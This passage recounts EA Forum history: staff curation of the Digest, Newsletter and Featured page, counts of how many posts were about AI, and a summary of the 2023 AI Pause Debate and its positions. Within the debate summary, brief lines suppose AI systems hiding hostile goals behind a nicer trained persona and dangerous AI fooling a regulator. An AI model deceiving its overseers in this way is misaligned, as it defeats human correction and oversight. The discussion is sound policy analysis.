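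In January 2023 one reader raised a more basic objection with Vaintrob and West, that staff should not decide which posts mattered. The reader added that much of the Forum's writing on AI was itself about how members of the community should organise their work. Vaintrob's answer to a similar complaint was that her argument did not depend on anyone's priorities. Even people who cared only about improving the Forum would spend too long on its font and too little on something like fact-checking, because the font is easier to discuss. This is a good argument that easily discussed topics get too much attention, but the remedy still required staff to sort posts by subject. In July 2023 she listed as one of its drawbacks that people might have taken from it a view of what is valuable that she did not hold.

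### The Digest, the Newsletter and curation

Staff chose the contents of the Digest, a weekly email, directly. Vaintrob explained in *Forum Digest* (2022) that it did not simply list the posts with the most karma. About 20 posts appeared on the Forum each day, so the Digest left out many good ones. She might prefer a question that still needed answers to one that already had plenty. Community posts faced a somewhat higher bar because they attract extra karma. In a rough check in 2023, she set aside the few posts at the top of each issue and found that the remaining Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. She had judged the two groups to be of similar quality, so she took the gap as a sign that karma still favoured Community posts slightly.

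At least one newcomer read the Digest as a guide to what people in EA considered important. The main lists in three issues from February and March 2023, which Vaintrob reposted on the Forum, recommend about 30 posts, 11 of them about AI. Each issue also has a separate list of five posts on the community and related matters.

*Posts we recommend from last week (Digest #125)* (2023) included a post by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies could do to reduce the danger, and one by Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, on why adding researchers does not seem to speed up AI safety work. It also included *There are no coherence theorems*, in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed a mathematical argument often used to predict how advanced AI would behave. The next issue, *Posts we recommend from last week (Digest #126)*, had Matthew Barnett's case for working on AI forecasting and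 two more posts by Karnofsky, one on what Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot revealed about AI risk. *Highlights from last week* (2023) included Anthropic's statement of its views on safety, Soares's comments on OpenAI's plans, and a post scoring predictions AI experts made in 2016.

In the clearest example of a sceptical post, Thornley disputes a premise of some arguments for AI risk without denying the risk. Three issues are too few to show a pattern, and a share of about a third would be evidence of bias only if AI made up a much smaller share of the good posts in those weeks. The Digest continued to carry criticism of EA while the Community section was new. Issue 125 listed a post arguing that bad actors were not the main problem in how EA was governed.

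The EA Newsletter reached far more people and drew on material from outside the Forum. In January 2024, Vaintrob reviewed its year in *2023: highlights from the year, from the EA Newsletter*. Each issue usually had three main items, and in eight of the first ten months of 2023 one of them was about AI. The March issue opened with GPT-4, described as probably not disastrous in itself but a step towards systems that might be. The April issue included a discussion of whether a moratorium on AI development might backfire by making competition worse. The other main items were mostly about global health, animals and pandemics.

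The same review includes Vaintrob's own list of notable writing on AI, with stars for the pieces she especially liked. She starred Katja Grace's argument for slowing AI down and *AGI and the EMH*, which argues from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors thought they would soon be either very rich or dead, they would have less reason to save, and rates would be higher. Vaintrob also listed Kelsey Piper's *The costs of caution* and a warning from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about how people were covering AI risk. The list has few pieces arguing outright that the danger is small, and Vaintrob said it had "big blind spots".

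Curation, the third way of singling out posts, puts a post in a prominent place on the site. Tremlett says this greatly increases the attention the post gets. It is much less clear which AI posts Vaintrob curated than which ones she put in the emails.

### How much of the Forum was about AI

*EA EDA* (2024), a Forum user's analysis of the site's data, counts how often each tag appeared in 2023. The AI safety tag was on more posts than any other. It came third in both comments and total karma, behind Community and "Building effective altruism". A post can have several tags, and the count leaves out anything users had deleted by May 2024.

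AI safety took the lead in March and kept it for the rest of the year. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. *EA EDA* treats these events as the likely cause. But the Community section had started only a few weeks earlier, so the timing alone can't rule it out as a cause. The section took Community posts out of the main list, which gave AI posts more room, and people may have written more AI posts because they were getting more readers.

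Events probably mattered more than the new section. AI safety's share of posts had started to climb in about autumn 2021, well before the section existed. The section also freed the same space for every other cause, but animal welfare grew only gradually, from 7.9% of posts near the start of the year to 13.9% at the end, and global health from 9.9% to 14.7%. Neither jumped in March as AI did. Finally, tags record what people chose to write about, which the release of GPT-4 could change at once, whereas a new layout had to influence readers first. Part of AI's lead came from posts about the community becoming rarer as the scandals faded.

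The section's effect on who read those AI posts could have been larger, but nobody appears to have measured it. As *EA EDA* points out, it is much easier to offer a strong opinion about AI from first principles than to assess the statistics of a nutrition trial. The argument about karma therefore suggests a side effect that Vaintrob and West did not discuss: with Community posts out of the way, general arguments about AI may have become the posts everyone could vote on. That would have helped broad speculation more than technical work. The tag for large language models was among the ten with the lowest average karma in 2023, which is consistent with this idea but hardly proves it.

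In 2025 a newcomer posted a screenshot of the front page and asked why at least six of its 11 threads were about AI when EA claimed to care about ten or so causes. One reply cited a 2024 survey in which 31% of people in EA ranked AI risk as their top priority and 29% ranked global health and poverty first. Another said most of EA's leaders had long put AI first, and that AI was also more fun to argue about online than poverty or animals. One screenshot is a poor sample, but if it was typical, AI's share of the front page was well above the share of people who put it first.

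### The featured page

Vaintrob's successor has since taken selection by staff much further. On 28 July 2026, *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a new Forum homepage of selected posts, with the old Frontpage one click away. Tremlett expected to add about six posts a week and chose them alone during the trial. To qualify, a post has to be clear, honest and readable, and able to change how an impartial altruist would use money or time. Posts with more than 100 karma are added automatically, as a check on the moderators' blind spots.

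Community posts do not get in that way, and moderators will rarely add them by hand. Tremlett's reason, which Vaintrob and West also gave in 2023, is that such posts are easy to engage with and so already get plenty of karma and readers. Most criticism of CEA would also stay off the page, unless it could affect where resources go, for instance by calling for a rival organisation. Posts must also be written from EA's point of view or show an understanding of it. Tremlett expects a growing share of writing about AI to fail that test as the subject attracts people from outside the movement.

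The page was an experiment, and Tremlett planned to decide whether to keep it after a few weeks of data. One user objected that it would draw more attention to already popular posts and leave valuable but unpopular ones unread. Another pointed out that the 100-karma rule might undermine itself, because posts missing from the default page would be less likely to reach 100 karma.

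## The AI Pause Debate of September 2023

Ben West conceived and ran the AI Pause Debate, which he announced on 8 September in *Debate series* (2023). Vaintrob, JP Addison and Jessica McCurdy, another CEA colleague, helped organise it, and Vaintrob made its picture with an image generator.

The debate was prompted by an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had published in March. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. West thought the letter was unlikely to stop anything, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk. He hoped a debate would clarify which policies were possible and what might go wrong with them, though he did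 not expect it to produce agreement.

West based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that published a lead essay with invited replies. He asked eleven people to write as individuals, and anyone else could comment or post under the same tag. Three essays appeared on 16 September, and the others followed at about one a day. Scott Alexander was to write a summary at the end.

Nine of the eleven people who had agreed to take part published an essay, according to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page. The list has nothing by the other two, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research and an anonymous professor. Several people West had not invited also posted, including Aaron Scher, who doubted that delaying dangerous AI was obviously better.

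### What a pause would consist of

David Manheim, a policy researcher, thought people could not usefully argue about a pause until they knew what it included. He wrote that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate, temporary pause, and that a company or country that stopped alone would give less responsible rivals an advantage. He wanted a treaty that would leave existing systems in use, ban some future models, require approval for others and let developers release the rest freely. Each ban would last until experts agreed that the type of system was safe.

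While they negotiated, Manheim wanted governments to make domestic developers report any model larger than GPT-3 and to enforce the laws that people were already breaking with AI. He also wanted them to immediately pass laws that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. No such body existed, so if governments failed to create one, the ban would apply to every system above that size.

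Manheim called AI an emergency partly because of existing dangers, but one reader pointed out that some of his examples, such as a model that could design chemical weapons, were specialised systems that a limit on large language models would not affect. Manheim replied that governments needed to track computing power in both cases, which supports monitoring but not a ban.

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) agreed with most of Manheim's post but wanted to go further. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers were among the most pessimistic about AI, and he thought humanity needed a pause of several decades. Manheim had said he could not support any existing proposal, partly because the necessary governments and companies had not agreed to one. Bensinger answered that new ideas never gain support if people wait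 for others to support them first. He also thought a voluntary six-month pause was worth having as a small step.

In the comments, Manheim and Bensinger argued about short pauses. Manheim expected developers to spend a pause gathering data, building infrastructure and improving their algorithms, so that progress would jump when it ended. If dangerous AI was three years away, he could imagine a 50% chance of controlling it after three years of steady work, but only 10% after a two-year pause and 18 hectic months, which would delay the danger by just six months. Bensinger thought researchers had no real prospect of solving the problem in three years, with or without a jump, so he preferred the extra six months, in which governments might step in. Both wanted a long, enforced moratorium, but they disagreed about a short pause because Bensinger thought the technical problem was much harder than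 Manheim did.

### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed any pause. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open AI models. She argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, depends on trying methods, noticing faults and correcting them. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and she thought their theories were mostly useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

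Belrose was optimistic about alignment because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers in whatever direction improves performance. She thought it would tend to remove any secret hostile plan, because the plan would not help the system do well in training. One commenter doubted this, saying that training might only teach a system to play a nicer character without changing its goals. The commenter added that the failure of MIRI's older research did not show that newer methods worked.

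Belrose's other main argument was about hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, if a pause stopped large training runs but not work on chips, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of this extra capacity, which people in the debate called a hardware or compute overhang, as soon as the pause ended. Belrose feared that this would produce a sudden leap in AI ability, leaving little time to find and fix faults. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting a pause slowly, but she doubted they would manage it carefully. She also expected research to move to countries without a pause or go underground.

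Manheim complained in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that Belrose was attacking a straw man. He said she had argued against a temporary pause in a few countries, while he had proposed national rules that would lead to a treaty, and that she had been able to read his essay a week earlier. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stopgap did not mean the treaty would follow.

Belrose then added a note to the top of her essay to separate two objections. She thought a global pause was very unlikely, and she thought a successful one would be harmful because enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. She put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the existential risk from failed alignment at only 1–2%. On those estimates, a successful pause would do much more harm than good even if it eliminated the alignment risk. Someone who put the risk of tyranny at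 5% and the risk from failed alignment at 50% would reach the opposite conclusion by the same arithmetic. Manheim asked whether she was imagining a world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections, and noted that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government. Belrose replied that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but she thought global government would very likely be necessary.

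Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the fullest argument for that view. He saw a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might choose this openly, or they might extend a short pause, as happened with Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Regulators could also make approval so difficult that they effectively banned the technology. Barnett thought governments would naturally extend a short pause, because nobody knew how to prove an AI system was safe and the growing overhang would make them more afraid to end the pause.

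A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. By one estimate, better algorithms for computer vision halved the computation needed for a given result every nine months. If both trends continued for a decade, with prices halving every 2.5 years, the cost of training a given system would fall by a factor of about 165,000. The estimate for algorithms was very uncertain, and a ban would slow both trends, but even much slower progress would eventually put advanced AI within reach of small groups. Barnett concluded that governments probably could not sustain a pause for more than a few decades without a global police state. He would have accepted even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for that was far too weak.

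### Taking the case to the public

Holly Elmore had begun campaigning for a pause that year, and her essay got the most karma in the debate. She wanted a global, indefinite moratorium on the most advanced models until it was safe to proceed. People in AI safety had mostly tried to influence companies and officials from inside, and she thought they were neglecting public pressure. She pointed to animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest against them, and the protests give the companies a reason to negotiate.

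Elmore cited a YouGov poll taken in the week after the open letter, in which 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. These polls show that most people did not find the idea absurd, but they are weak evidence of how many would vote or march for it.

Elmore answered the objection that "pause AI" was too vague by arguing that campaigners should tell politicians what a law must achieve and leave the drafting to others. She also thought a simple demand was harder to distort than a call for "alignment" or "regulation", and that it would put the burden on companies to prove their products safe. She conceded that an overhang could make a pause dangerous, but she expected the benefit of extra time to outweigh that danger. She worried most that a polarising politician might adopt the slogan and turn the other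 side against it.

### What Alexander found in common

Alexander (2023) summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought*, published on 10 October. He found some agreement about what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as GPT-4's, and allow smaller ones. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring advanced chips and abroad by refusing to export them. He sorted the proposals into five groups.

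| Position | What would happen | Who argued for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for about six months | Nobody, in Alexander's view | Progress may jump afterwards |
| Surgical pause | Leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous | The anonymous laboratory researcher | Nobody may recognise the moment |
| Regulatory pause | Developers stop until a regulator can approve new models | Manheim, Thomas Larsen | Dangerous AI might fool the regulator |
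| Total stop | Governments halt advanced AI for as long as they can | Bensinger, Elmore | Training keeps getting cheaper |
| No pause | Development continues | Belrose | Alignment may be harder than she thinks |

The surgical pause also depends on how far behind rivals are. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and stay ahead, but only if it knew the size of its lead.

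Alexander said the organisers could find nobody to defend what the letter actually asked for, although many participants had signed it. He described the letter as a compromise that people had signed to support something else. Alexander slightly overstated this, because Bensinger did favour a short voluntary pause, but only as a first step.

The five positions help explain why people talked past one another. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, had advised readers on the first day that an undefined "pause" most likely meant a government limit on the computation used in training. Belrose's overhang argument is strong against a fixed pause of that kind but weaker against Manheim's system of approvals, which had no date when all restrictions would end. Elmore emailed Alexander to object that his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one came too much from opponents. She wrote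 that most campaigners wanted a long pause that left time for regulation and allowed for the possibility that alignment would never work.

Participants also disagreed about facts, including whether researchers needed stronger models to make progress and whether treaties could restrain a technology this useful. A commenter named Gerald Monroe argued that powerful countries had never given up anything comparable, and used nuclear weapons as his main example. Manheim replied that treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments had banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Monroe persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, but not that it was nearly impossible.

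Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement came from different predictions rather than different values, which gave him hope that evidence would eventually settle it. He was also surprised that some people expected AI to be safe by default. Alexander had opened his summary by saying that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world, but this included both Belrose, who put the chance at 1–2%, and Bensinger, who was nearly certain.

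Alexander was willing to try a regulatory or surgical pause. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but he thought a world without AI would more likely than not collapse or decline badly within a century.

### What the format added

Some readers were glad that staff had chosen a subject. In a comment on West's announcement, Chris Leong wrote that the Forum would not always get to the most important topics by itself, and that CEA or the moderators should sometimes direct attention to them. Leong also suggested that two people with opposite views write up any such debate together.

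James Herbert thought West had left out public campaigners and suggested inviting PauseAI, a protest group. West replied that he expected Elmore to represent that view, and she confirmed it. Will Rinehart made a stronger objection, calling the essays "legally naive" because none mentioned the First Amendment or *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a cryptographer challenged US limits on publishing encryption code on free-speech grounds. A ban that extended to sharing algorithms could face the same challenge. West said he would be excited to see a post about it, and Rinehart began writing one.

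West gave a similar answer to a reader who wanted debates on other causes. He had no plans for any, but said it wasn't hard to email a few people and ask them to write, and encouraged others to do so.

The essays gave readers several developed positions within ten days, but the authors seldom answered one another. Alexander complained that most had "posted their manifesto and went home", except in the comments on Belrose's essay. That essay received 167 comments, while Manheim's, which he had written to frame the discussion, received ten. Bensinger and Manheim also answered each other, and their exchange identified their disagreement more precisely than either essay had. A format that required each author to answer one opponent might have produced more such exchanges.

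### After the debate

On 27 October, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world was far from ready even for early versions of models that could cause a catastrophe. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one, with rules in only some countries or a ban on large training runs that left developers free to improve algorithms and build up hardware. He shared some of Belrose's worries about a pause, but not her optimism about AI.

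Elmore later founded PauseAI's US branch, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. When another user guessed in June 2025 that most people in EA would oppose a pause, Elmore replied in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that these people saw themselves as a technocratic elite and did not want to stop AI's momentum.

The Forum held more debate weeks under Toby Tremlett and added a scale on which readers could mark their position. In July 2024 the question was whether the welfare of AI systems should be an EA priority. In March 2025 it was whether to work on preventing human extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. West's 2023 announcement did not include a vote, so there is no comparable record of what readers thought about a pause.

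People have continued to confuse different kinds of pause. In Alexander's later satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a pause agreed between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. By late 2026, AI laboratories were proposing limits themselves. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree on ceilings for AI ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure would be easy to game.
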